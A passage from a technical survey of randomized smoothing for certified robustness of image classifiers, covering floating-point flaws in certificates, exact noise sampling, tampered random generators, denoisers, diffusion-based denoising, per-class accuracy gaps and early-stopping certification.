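Theorem 1 itself is correct, but it applies only if $f$ receives $x+\varepsilon$ and not a rounded version of it.

### False certificates for whole images

The same test works on images if $f$ applies it to every pixel value and returns 1 only when every value passes. With $\sigma=1$, this classifier gets the largest possible radius, 3.81, at whichever image it stores. Voráček and Hein then raised 512 randomly chosen values of each CIFAR-10 test image by one level, which moves the image by less than 0.09. By the theorem, label 1 should have kept more than 99.9% of the vote, but its share fell to 20% or less for every image.

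They also built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which they sorted into two groups of classes. The classifier stores all 1,000 images and runs the exact-equality test for each one. If a noisy copy passes the test for a stored image, it gets that image's label. If it fails every test, its label depends only on whether the first pixel value is bright or dark. An attacker can shift almost every value by one level, which makes the tests fail, and change the first value by 240 levels, which sets the label. This perturbation has an ℓ2 size of about 0.97, so each of the 1,000 images has an adversarial example within distance 1 despite being certified at radius 3.

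Ordinary linear layers and ReLUs can carry out the equality tests, so the classifier could pass for a standard network. Voráček and Hein warn that a company could combine it with a normal image classifier to make a model that behaves normally on most inputs but earns fake certificates on a test set the company already knew. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which car makers' software detected laboratory tests and lowered emissions only during those tests.

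### Rounding inside the classifier

Rounding errors inside $f$ do no harm, because the certifier counts the labels the program actually returns. They can undermine certificates computed from a network's weights. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that such certificates describe an ideal network with exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network's outputs depend on the precision and order of its operations. For example, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They built networks whose behaviour changes with such differences, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

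A smoothing certifier avoids this problem only if it queries the same implementation that users will query. For example, a certificate for a 32-bit model does not apply to its 16-bit version.

### Sampling the rounded noise exactly

The rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are about $10^{-8}$, so one remedy is to round noisy images to a much coarser grid before passing them to $f$. On a grid with a spacing of about 0.01, these errors would change about one rounded value in a million. Voráček and Hein estimate very roughly that the errors could not change any rounded value in 99.7% of noisy CIFAR-10 images and 86% of noisy ImageNet images. The certifier could count the rest as votes against the label. In 16-bit arithmetic the errors are around $10^{-4}$, and almost no noisy image would be safe. Coarse rounding also does not fix errors in the program that generates the Gaussian noise.

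Their full repair keeps the coarse rounding but never computes a noisy real number. It works for quantized inputs, whose values come from a fixed list, such as the whole brightness levels from 0 to 255:

1. Put a rounding step in front of $f$ that moves each noisy value to the nearest whole level between $-k$ and $255+k$, for some large whole number $k$. This step counts as part of the base classifier, so Theorem 1 applies to the combination.
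2. Work out how likely Gaussian noise is to shift a value by each whole number of levels. The probability of a shift of $j$ levels is the area under the Gaussian curve from $j-\tfrac12$ to $j+\tfrac12$. Software for exact arithmetic can compute these areas to as many digits as necessary.
3. Add the probabilities up from the lowest shift to the highest and multiply the running totals by $2^{64}$. This gives a table of breakpoints. Draw a random 64-bit whole number and read off the shift whose interval contains it.
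4. Add the shift to the pixel value and clip the result to the allowed range. All the numbers are whole, so the addition is exact.
5. If the random number lands exactly on a breakpoint, the table does not settle the shift. Count that copy as a vote against the label.
6. Run $f$ on the resulting copies, count the labels and compute the radius as in CERTIFY.

The copies now have exactly the distribution that true Gaussian noise would have after rounding, provided the random whole numbers come from fair coin flips. Step 5 rarely matters, since the chance that even one draw triggers it is below four in a million for 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture. The choice of $k$ does not affect soundness, although a small $k$ could lower accuracy. In the one-dimensional counterexample, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, safely below 0.82.

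For real-valued inputs, the certifier can round $x$ to a nearby grid point $x'$, certify $x'$ and subtract the distance between them from the radius. With 3,072 coordinates and a grid spacing of 1/1000, the loss is at most 0.028. (Voráček and Hein state 0.055, but their own formula gives half that.)

The table shows the seconds per image that certification took on one graphics processor, with 100,000 copies for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

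| | Standard procedure | Exact, noise reused across images | Exact, fresh noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.82 | 9.87 | 31.70 |
| ImageNet | 8.65 | 8.67 | 129 |

Computing the breakpoints took another four to six minutes, once per noise level. Reusing one set of noise for a whole test set leaves each certificate valid at its stated $\alpha$, although failures on different images are no longer independent. $f$ must be fixed before anyone draws the noise, since otherwise a developer could fit the model to those particular copies. A deployed vote needs fresh noise for every query, so the "negligible" overhead that Voráček and Hein report applies only to certifying test sets. Fresh exact noise made their ImageNet runs about 15 times slower, which they attribute to their implementation.

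### What happens with ordinary classifiers

Certified accuracy barely changed when Voráček and Hein applied the repair to networks that Salman and colleagues had trained. On CIFAR-10, it went from 60.2% to 60.0% at radius 0.5 with $\sigma=0.25$, and from 11.0% to 11.2% at radius 2 with $\sigma=1$. Across all their CIFAR-10 comparisons, the largest difference was one percentage point, or five images out of 500, and the differences went in both directions, as they would from sampling noise.

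Such close agreement would be surprising if these networks relied on the last digits of noisy pixel values, because the coarse rounding erases those digits. The flaw has been proved possible, but nobody has clearly observed it in an ordinary smoothed model. The old certificates are still not sound, because label counts aren't enough to determine whether $f$ depends on the last digits. The repair matters most when the model comes from someone with a reason to want a false certificate.

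According to Voráček and Hein, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) did report an attack on the certificates of ordinary smoothed models, as well as on other kinds of certificate. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result. They suspected that the attack compared plain majority votes without a confidence test and retried many perturbations, so the label changes it found could have been unlucky votes.

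Jin and colleagues have stronger evidence on other certificates. The certified radius of a linear classifier is exact, so it leaves no margin for rounding errors. Their attack broke the certificates of more than half of the random linear classifiers they tried when they measured the perturbation with ordinary floating-point software, and fewer when they used a stricter measurement. Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a safe fix, because the error grows with the number of features and operations. They recommend interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for every calculation.

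Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found the same contrast between ordinary and malicious models for certificates based on a limit on how fast a network's output can change. On three ordinarily trained networks, a search found no false certificates for test images at the standard radii. Murray then altered the weights by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors behind. This lowered the handwritten-digit network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the search found 24 false certificates among its 9,549. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, the search found that 7.9% of the certificates were false.

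Not all certifiers have adopted exact sampling. In 2026, Khilji and colleagues still stated their confidence results for real arithmetic and did not claim soundness in floating point.

### Low-precision and integer networks

Lower precision makes rounding errors larger. Murray's search found false certificates at radii of up to about 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic and up to about 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic. Exact sampling works well at low precision. Voráček and Hein used $k$ = 1,530 levels for CIFAR-10, so no noisy value exceeds 1,785. The 16-bit format can hold every whole number up to 2,048 exactly, so any rounding happens later, inside $f$.

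Some phones and embedded devices run networks using only whole-number arithmetic. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, adapted smoothing to such networks and reported accuracy similar to that of floating-point smoothing, at four to five times the speed. They used noise from the discrete Gaussian, which gives each whole number a probability proportional to the height of the Gaussian curve at that point. They rejected rounded Gaussian noise because they considered its rounding error too hard to account for.

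Voráček and Hein could not verify the proof. One step relies on the inverse of the discrete distribution to recover the original probability, but that inverse is a step function and gives the same value for many different probabilities. The method can also certify only whole multiples of the spacing between levels, even though a change of one level in two pixels has length $\sqrt2$ times that spacing. Their own repair resolves the objection to rounded noise by treating the rounding as part of the classifier, so it needs no separate error term. An integer-only network could serve as $f$ in that procedure.

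### Tampered random number generators

Exact sampling still needs fair coin flips. Most software gets them from a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence. Voráček and Hein recommend a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. Running $f$ on noisy copies and counting the labels is an efficient test, so a secure generator should not noticeably raise the failure rate above $\alpha$.

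An attacker may also tamper with the random number generator. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson showed in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that this can make the certification overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute, did not detect the tampering at their default settings.

Dahiya and colleagues propose testing the Gaussian noise as well as the raw random bits, using several tests and samples of around 100,000 values, because no single test reliably caught every attack. They also want generator designs that outsiders can examine, and code reviews that look for hidden backdoors. The full NIST suite takes hours, so they suggest separate tests for approving a system and for monitoring it in use. Passing any of these tests does not prove that a generator has not been tampered with.

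In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) surveyed the main machine-learning frameworks and found none that ran its generators through a full set of statistical tests. Keras, a widely used framework, sets its default seed from a fixed piece of text. Their tool, RNGGuard, replaces insecure random functions while a program runs, and can also test the numbers they produce. In an ordinary training run, replacement raised the time per pass through the data from 15 to 22 seconds, and continuous testing raised it to 132 seconds. They did not measure the slowdown for smoothing. The tests use only 100 values at a time, far fewer than Dahiya and colleagues recommend, so they could miss subtle tampering.

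### Noise that outsiders can check

A certificate would be easier to trust if outsiders could reproduce the noise and confirm that the certifier had not picked a favourable draw. Public randomness beacons, which publish fresh random values on a schedule, offer a way to do this. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses one to audit private datasets. The data holder first registers a cryptographic fingerprint of every item. A beacon value published later, which the holder can't predict, determines which items the holder must reveal, and anyone can check the selection.

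Repeated attempts would defeat the scheme. In one example, a holder with ten bad items among 1,000 escapes a 10% sample with probability 0.35, but five hidden attempts raise the chance of escaping at least once to 0.88. The protocol therefore allows only one registration under a name agreed in advance. CERTIFY has the same weakness if someone reruns it until it succeeds.

A smoothing certifier could follow the same order by registering the model version, the input and the settings before taking the seed from the beacon. The NIST beacon releases 512 random bits a minute (*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, 2025), but 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture need about a trillion, so the beacon value would have to seed a cryptographically secure generator. The certifier could also combine several independent sources, so that the seed stays random as long as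 one of them is honest. Public noise is suitable only for issuing certificates, because in live votes the attacker must not know the noise in advance.

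## Making an existing classifier accurate under noise

Exact sampling and fair random numbers make a certificate valid, but not necessarily useful. The smoothed classifier is accurate and has a large certified radius only if $f$ labels most noisy copies of an image correctly, and few classifiers do this without help.

### Why ordinary classifiers fail

Noise with $\sigma=0.25$ has a standard deviation of about 64 brightness levels at each pixel value. Cohen and colleagues point out that natural images and noisy images therefore hardly overlap. Ordinary training includes no noisy images, so it doesn't teach a classifier to label them correctly.

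Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, measured the accuracy of an unmodified ResNet-50 after smoothing. Its certified accuracy was 32% at ℓ2 radius 0.25, 4% at 0.5 and zero at 1.0. The smoothed version that reached 4% labelled only 12% of ImageNet images correctly with no attacker.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2020) reports the accuracy on each class for smoothed networks that had only ordinary training. On ImageNet, the median class accuracy was 78% without noise, 52% at $\sigma=0.12$, 10% at $\sigma=0.25$ and zero at $\sigma=0.5$. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$, accuracy was 98% on one class and zero on at least eight of the other nine, which suggests that the network gave nearly every noisy image the same label.

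Other kinds of noise cause the same problem. With Laplace noise on CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy at ℓ1 radius 0.5 of 10.6% after ordinary training, which is about chance level, and 55.7% after training with noise.

### Training on noisy images

The simplest remedy is to train $f$ on noisy images, adding fresh Gaussian noise to each image every time it is used, with the same $\sigma$ as in the vote. Cohen and colleagues took this method from Lecuyer and colleagues. It lowers the network's average loss over noisy copies. This average is never smaller than the loss computed from the averaged probabilities, so lowering it also limits the latter, which is closer to what the vote measures.

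In Salman and colleagues' comparison, noise training raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 52%. The developer still has to choose $\sigma$, and no single value is best at every radius. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' best results on ImageNet, with the noise level for radius 2.0 taken from their detailed results.

| ℓ2 radius | Best $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with no attacker |
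|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The two-label formula explains the pattern. To certify a radius of 1.0, $p_A$ must be at least 99.997% at $\sigma=0.25$, 97.7% at $\sigma=0.5$ or 84.1% at $\sigma=1$. More noise lowers the share of votes that the correct label needs, but it also hides more of the image, so the correct label gets a smaller share. At $\sigma=0.25$, even 100,000 unanimous votes are too few to show that $p_A$ meets the threshold. The threshold is easier to meet at $\sigma=1$, but the network mislabels more than half of the images at that noise level.

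Mohapatra and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10. As they raised $\sigma$ from 0.12 to 3.0, the average certified radius of correctly labelled images grew from 0.34 to 1.80. The average radius over all images, counting mislabelled ones as zero, rose from 0.28 to about 0.5 at $\sigma=0.5$, then fell to 0.32 at $\sigma=3.0$.

Later training methods raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% with plain noise to 56% or 57%. Salman, Yang and colleagues trained the network on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. MACER trains directly for a large certified radius, and Boosting averages an ensemble of noise-trained networks. However, all of these methods require training the classifier, which a customer of a commercial API cannot do.

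### Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier

Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans up its inputs. The system adds noise to the image as before, passes each noisy copy through a denoiser $D$, a network that tries to remove the noise, and gives the result to the original classifier. The smoothed classifier becomes

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c\in\mathcal{Y}}\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(D(x+\varepsilon))=c\big),\qquad\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I).$$

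The denoiser acts after the noise is added, so it counts as part of the base classifier and the proof needs no change. Its mistakes can reduce the votes for the correct label but cannot make the certificate unsound. For example, if it makes a dog look like a cat, the correct label loses that vote.

Earlier defences used denoisers to remove the attacker's perturbation, and stronger attacks broke them. The denoiser's task is easier here because it only has to remove Gaussian noise, whose distribution the defender chose. The vote then protects against the attacker.

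Salman and colleagues compared two ways of training the denoiser. The usual one is to minimise the mean squared error between the denoised image and the clean one:

$$L_{\text{MSE}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|D(x+\varepsilon)-x\|_2^2.$$

This needs only a collection of clean images, without labels and without the classifier. But a denoiser can score well on average pixel error and still erase the few details that the classifier relies on. The stability loss instead penalises changes in the classifier's answer:

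$$L_{\text{stab}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log F_{f(x)}\big(D(x+\varepsilon)\big)\right].$$

Here $F_c$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to label $c$, and $f(x)$ is its label for the clean image. The loss is small when the classifier assigns high probability to $f(x)$ on the denoised image. Training changes only the denoiser. Using the true labels in place of $f(x)$ worked about equally well.

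The denoiser trained with the stability loss leaves strange artifacts, so its images look worse to a person than those from the denoiser trained with squared error, but it gives higher certified accuracy. On ImageNet, training with the stability loss from scratch required too much computation, so Salman and colleagues trained with squared error first and then fine-tuned with the stability loss.

### Surrogates for a classifier that shows only labels

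Minimising the stability loss requires gradients, which measure how small changes to the denoised image affect the classifier's probabilities. A customer with label-only access cannot compute them. Salman and colleagues therefore trained the denoiser without querying the target, using surrogate classifiers whose weights they had, and then placed it in front of the target.

The table shows the certified accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The surrogates in the black-box row were the smaller networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, used one at a time.

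| ℓ2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 32% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Denoiser trained on surrogates (black-box) | 48% | 31% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Denoiser trained on the target (white-box) | 50% | 33% | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| Classifier retrained on noisy images | 62% | 52% | 45% | 39% | 29% |

On ImageNet at radius 0.5, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 31% without access to the target's weights, and to 33% with access. However, the surrogate models used to train the denoiser had a similar design to the target and the same training data. On CIFAR-10, where the target was a 110-layer network and the surrogates were 14 networks of various designs, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 20% without access to the weights and 41% with access. Training on surrogates may therefore reduce certified accuracy more for other models than the ImageNet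 results suggest.

Denoisers trained only with the stability loss needed many surrogate classifiers to work on an unseen network, but denoisers trained first with squared error did about as well with one surrogate as with 14. Starting with squared error probably keeps the denoised images close to natural ones, which any classifier can label.

Adding a denoiser was still much less effective than retraining the classifier, and the gap widened with the radius. At radius 1.5, the retrained network certified 29% of images and the black-box combination of denoiser and classifier certified 4%. Salman and colleagues used two common denoisers, which they did not claim were the best available, and expected better ones to help.

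### Four commercial vision services

Salman and colleagues also tested their method on four commercial services whose models were secret: Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition and Clarifai. Each service returns labels with confidence scores, but the experiment used only the top label, without its score.

They took 100 random images from the ImageNet validation set and made 100 noisy copies of each at $\sigma=0.25$, keeping the number of copies low to save money. One run used 10,000 queries per service. They compared each service alone with the same service behind two kinds of denoiser, one trained with squared error alone and one fine-tuned on ResNet surrogates. Both kinds improved certified accuracy on all four services, and the fine-tuned denoisers were generally the best.

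The experiment shows that an outsider can compute smoothing certificates for a commercial model without the provider's help, and that a denoiser trained on public networks also works on models of unknown design. This partly addresses the concern about closely related surrogates.

The test gives little information about how robust such a system can be. With 100 copies and $\alpha=0.001$, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 0.375, so the test could not reach the radius of 0.5 at which the ResNet-50 results are usually quoted. CERTIFY abstains unless the guessed label gets at least 66 of the 100 votes. A run with 1,000 copies on the Azure service produced higher certified accuracy. Because the sample was only 100 images, each figure also has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

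As with any model behind an API, the certificates cover only the vote, and they hold only while the provider leaves the model unchanged. The results are for the services as they were in 2020, so they demonstrate the method but do not rate any current product.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

Diffusion models, which generate images, soon provided much better denoisers. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, so developers train it to recover clean images at every noise level. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a publicly available diffusion model to remove noise from images before passing them to a publicly available classifier, without training either model.

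The only adjustment was to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing adds noise to the full image, giving $x+\sigma z$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. A diffusion model expects a mixture in which the image itself becomes fainter as the noise grows:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,z.$$

The number $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases. Multiplying the smoothed input by $\sqrt{a_t}$ gives $\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{a_t}\,\sigma z$, and this has the expected form when

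$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-a_t}{a_t}.$$

The system finds the step $t$ that satisfies this equation, scales the noisy image by $\sqrt{a_t}$ and runs the model. For $\sigma=1$, this is the step where $a_t=0.5$, so the system multiplies the image by 0.71. These models use pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so Carlini and colleagues halved the resulting radius to convert it to the usual units.

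The system runs the diffusion model only once per noisy copy. A generator normally takes hundreds of small steps, each of which estimates the clean image and then mixes in fresh noise. These steps produce sharper pictures, but the fresh noise destroys information about the original, and the model fills the gaps with invented details. A single step gives a blurry picture that mostly keeps the right content, and ordinary classifiers labelled the blurry pictures more accurately than the sharper ones. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that extra random steps lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet, using the same diffusion model and classifier.

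The fresh noise seems to be the cause, because a multi-step method that adds none did better than a single step. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=1$, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% and a stronger classifier's from 50.8% to 54.0%. It ran the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy instead of once.

Even when used as a one-step denoiser, the diffusion model beats a denoiser built for that purpose. Carlini and colleagues attributed this advantage to the range of noise levels in its training. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of $\sigma=0.5$, the classifier labeled 60.1% correctly when the denoiser was trained only on that noise level. Training on three levels, including that one, raised this to 68.1%, and training on the full range used for diffusion models raised it to 72.3%.

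On ImageNet, the combination had a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.0. The best earlier methods, which all trained special classifiers, had reached 57% and 44.6%. Accuracy with no attacker was 82.8% at $\sigma=0.25$, compared with 67% for Cohen and colleagues' network. The denoiser does not depend on the classifier, so the method works unmodified with label-only access.

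The advantage disappears at larger radii. Carlini and colleagues' own table lists slightly better earlier results at radius 1.5 (39.8% against 38.1%) and radius 2 (30.4% against 29.5%), although they state that they beat earlier methods up to radius 2. At radius 3, they certified 13.1% of images and the best earlier method certified 23.4%. Their explanation is that a diffusion model given very heavy noise invents content, sometimes from another class, which misleads the classifier.

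The result was also partly due to the classifier, which had 305 million parameters, an ordinary accuracy of 88.6% and extra training data. On CIFAR-10 with the same denoiser, a classifier trained on a larger dataset certified 63.0% of images at radius 0.5, while one trained on CIFAR-10 alone certified 55.7%. Fine-tuning the weaker classifier on denoised images raised its percentage to 63.8%, but required access to its weights.

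### Adapting the classifier to the denoiser

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, explain why fine-tuning helps. A diffusion model works by estimating the noise and subtracting it. If the true noise is $z$ and the estimate is $\hat z$, the denoised image is

$$\hat x=x+\sigma(z-\hat z).$$

Any error in the estimate therefore remains in the denoised image, multiplied by $\sigma$. The classifier receives images unlike those it trained on, and the difference grows with the noise level. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for the noise that, after denoising, most harmed the classifier's predictions, and trained the classifier on the resulting images. They report higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of handwritten digits, and describe the results as a new state of the art. Their method requires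 more than output labels, since both the search and the training use the classifier's gradients.

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) combines the denoiser and the classifier in one network. It first trains the network to give matching internal representations to the same image at neighbouring noise levels, from nearly clean to pure noise. It then fine-tunes the network separately for each $\sigma$ to label noisy images. The network takes much less compute to run because it never produces a denoised picture.

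*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds random noise into the layers of a network whose output can change by at most twice the change in its input. The certificate uses the gap between the network's two highest scores, so it needs access to those scores as well as a special architecture.

The table compares these methods on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each column.

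| | No attacker | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Dhar and colleagues, 2026 | 72.3% | 55.6% | 41.1% | 32.7% | 24.8% |

The newest methods in the table are not the best at small radii. Lei and colleagues report an average gain of 5.3 points over the diffusion method, but they reran that method with a smaller classifier (81.35% ordinary accuracy). In their rerun it certified 61.0% at radius 0.5, ten points below the figure Carlini and colleagues published. The comparison is fair between models of similar size, but the original pair of large models still has higher certified accuracy at radii 0.5 and 1.0. Dhar and colleagues say they surpass the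 leading certified defences, but their comparison omits diffusion denoisers, and their figures are below the 2022 figures at all four radii.

Lei and colleagues lead by only two to three points at radii 1.5 and 2.0, and they tested 500 images, so each figure has a standard error of about two points. They also used 100,000 noisy copies per image, ten times as many as Carlini and colleagues. The tenfold increase raised certified accuracy at those radii by one point for a smaller version of their network.

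*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported a higher certified accuracy of 53.0% at radius 1.5, up from an earlier best of 36.0%. Its method takes an extra vote over several versions of each denoised image. When Lei and colleagues reran it with their smaller classifier, they got 28.2%. The gap could come from the classifier, the settings or both, and the rerun does not show which. Certified accuracies from different papers often depend as much on the size of the classifier as on the quality of the method.

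*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to perform well at both small and large radii with one system. It starts from the diffusion method and adds a network that selects the noise level $\sigma$ for each input, choosing between 0.5 and 1.0 on ImageNet. Because Theorem 1 assumes a fixed $\sigma$, the selection needs its own guarantee.

### Some classes lose more than others

These figures are averages over all classes, so they can hide large differences between classes. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images, smoothed them with the same noise and measured the accuracy on each class.

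| $\sigma$ | Least accurate class | Most accurate class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% |
| 0.50 | 42% | 82% |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% |

In one example at $\sigma=1$, the smoothed classifier labelled 22% of cats and 68% of ships correctly, a gap of 46 points. At $\sigma=0.12$, the gap between the best and worst classes was about 25 points.

Mohapatra and colleagues trace the effect to the shape of the region in which $f$ returns each label. Suppose there are two labels and $f$ returns $A$ only inside a ball of radius 1. In $d$ dimensions, a noisy copy of the ball's centre typically lands about $\sigma\sqrt d$ away. Once that distance exceeds 1, most copies fall outside the ball, so $A$ loses the vote even at the centre and the smoothed classifier never returns it. This happens at $\sigma=0.651$ in 3 dimensions and at $\sigma=0.141$ in 50. A region shaped like a narrow,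 infinite cone does not vanish, but its tip recedes in proportion to $\sigma$. Smoothing therefore reassigns inputs from classes with compact regions to classes with wide ones.

For images, the same argument gives a limit that does not depend on the number of pixels. All possible images fit inside a ball of radius $\sqrt d/2$ around uniform grey. If a class's region lay entirely within that ball, CERTIFY could not certify any image of that class at $\sigma=0.708$ or above. CERTIFY does certify images at $\sigma=1$ for noise-trained networks, so some of their regions must extend well beyond the range of possible images.

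Training on noisy images counteracts the shrinking by pushing the regions outwards. At $\sigma=0.12$, it raised the accuracy of the worst CIFAR-10 class from zero to 67%. But compact classes expand more than others because more of their images are near the boundary, and at high noise levels some of them expand into space that belongs to other classes.

Mohapatra and colleagues trained the network on 10, 25 or 50 noisy copies of each image at a time instead of one, but this did not solve the problem. With 10 copies, the accuracy of the worst class rose from 55% to 68% at $\sigma=0.25$ but only from 22% to 28% at $\sigma=1$. With 50 copies, it fell to 48% and 3%, respectively. They did not test denoisers, so their results do not show how evenly a diffusion model spreads the accuracy loss across classes.

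Mohapatra and colleagues recommend limiting the use of large $\sigma$ and adapting the training noise to the shape of the data. However, a smaller $\sigma$ proportionally reduces the largest radius that a given number of copies can certify. An operator who needs large radii can at least measure certified accuracy for each class before choosing $\sigma$.

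## The computing cost of the vote and ways to reduce it

Smoothing runs $f$ once for every noisy copy, so its computing time is proportional to the number of copies. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor, while predicting a label with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues calculate in *RRISE* (2026) that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at 110 seconds per image would take more than 1,500 processor-hours. The usual test on 500 images takes about 15 processor-hours.

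The table extends these figures to a large model that needs one second of processor time per query, and to an API that charges a tenth of a cent per query. Both rates are illustrative round numbers, and the total processor time and total charge scale in proportion to them.

| Noisy copies | 2019 ImageNet classifier | Model at 1 second per query | API at $0.001 per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | $0.10 |
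| 1,000 | about 1 second | 17 minutes | $1 |
| 100,000 | 110 seconds | 28 hours | $100 |

The noisy copies are independent, so an operator can process them in parallel to shorten the wait, but the total computation and the bill stay the same. A diffusion denoiser, if used, adds to the computation because it must also run on every copy.

An operator who only has to answer queries can use the vote that needs less computation. A system that accepts only certified inputs has to run certification on every input it receives, and most of the work on reducing the computation needed for smoothing addresses this case.

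The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer copies, though this lowers the largest radius that the sample can certify. At $\sigma=1$ and $\alpha=0.001$, 19 unanimous votes are enough to certify a modest radius of 0.5. The standard procedure uses 100,000 copies on such an image because it sets the number before counting any votes.

### Stopping early without spoiling the bound

To certify a chosen radius $r$, the certifier has to show that $p_A$ is above $\Phi(r/\sigma)$, which is 0.691 for $r=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$. Recomputing the Clopper–Pearson bound at the same $\alpha$ after every copy, and stopping as soon as it passes this threshold, raises the failure probability because each check adds another chance of error. If the true $p_A$ is just below the threshold and the certifier checks after every copy from the 100th to the 100,000th, the chance of a false certificate is a few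 percent instead of 0.1%.

A certifier can safely abstain on an unpromising image at any point, because an abstention is never a false certificate. It can also stop when the remaining votes can no longer change the result. With 100,000 planned copies and a threshold of 0.691, about 69,600 votes for $A$ guarantee success, so a unanimous vote could end there, which saves only 30% of the copies. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) extends this idea to statistical tests in general. Its procedure repeatedly computes the probability that the full-size test would succeed, assuming that the claim being tested is false, and stops once that probability is high enough.

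Voráček applies confidence sequences to smoothing. A confidence sequence gives a new bound as the votes come in, and with probability at least $1-\alpha$ all of its bounds are simultaneously correct. The certifier can therefore check the bound at any point and stop sampling for any reason.

One construction checks the votes only when the number of copies doubles, and gives the $k$-th check an allowance of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$, the same division of $\alpha$ as for an unlimited number of queries. Checking after every copy would make the allowances shrink much faster, while a bound computed at 1,024 copies is nearly as good as one computed at 1,500. With this schedule, a unanimous vote certifies the radius of 0.5 after 32 copies.

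The other construction uses an imaginary betting game. For each candidate value $p$ of the top-label probability, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next copy will get label $A$. The payouts make the game fair if $p$ is the true value. Let $x_i$ be 1 if copy $i$ gets label $A$ and 0 otherwise, and let $q_i$ be the fraction of the money staked on $A$. After $t$ copies, the gambler has

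$$W_t(p)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(\frac{q_i}{p}\right)^{x_i}\left(\frac{1-q_i}{1-p}\right)^{1-x_i}.$$

Voráček sets $q_i=(H+\tfrac12)/i$, where $H$ is the number of votes for $A$ so far, so the stakes follow the observed share. In a fair game, the probability that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ times the starting amount is at most $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.001$, the certifier can therefore discard any $p$ for which the gambler's money has reached 1,000 times the starting amount. It certifies the radius once it has discarded every $p$ up to the threshold, which takes 25 copies if the vote is unanimous.

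Real votes are less clear-cut. The table shows the average number of copies needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image can be certified at a given radius. The comparison method, by Horváth and colleagues (2022), tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies in turn and gives each attempt a quarter of $\alpha$.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed sample sizes | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
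| Repeated checks with shrinking allowances | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

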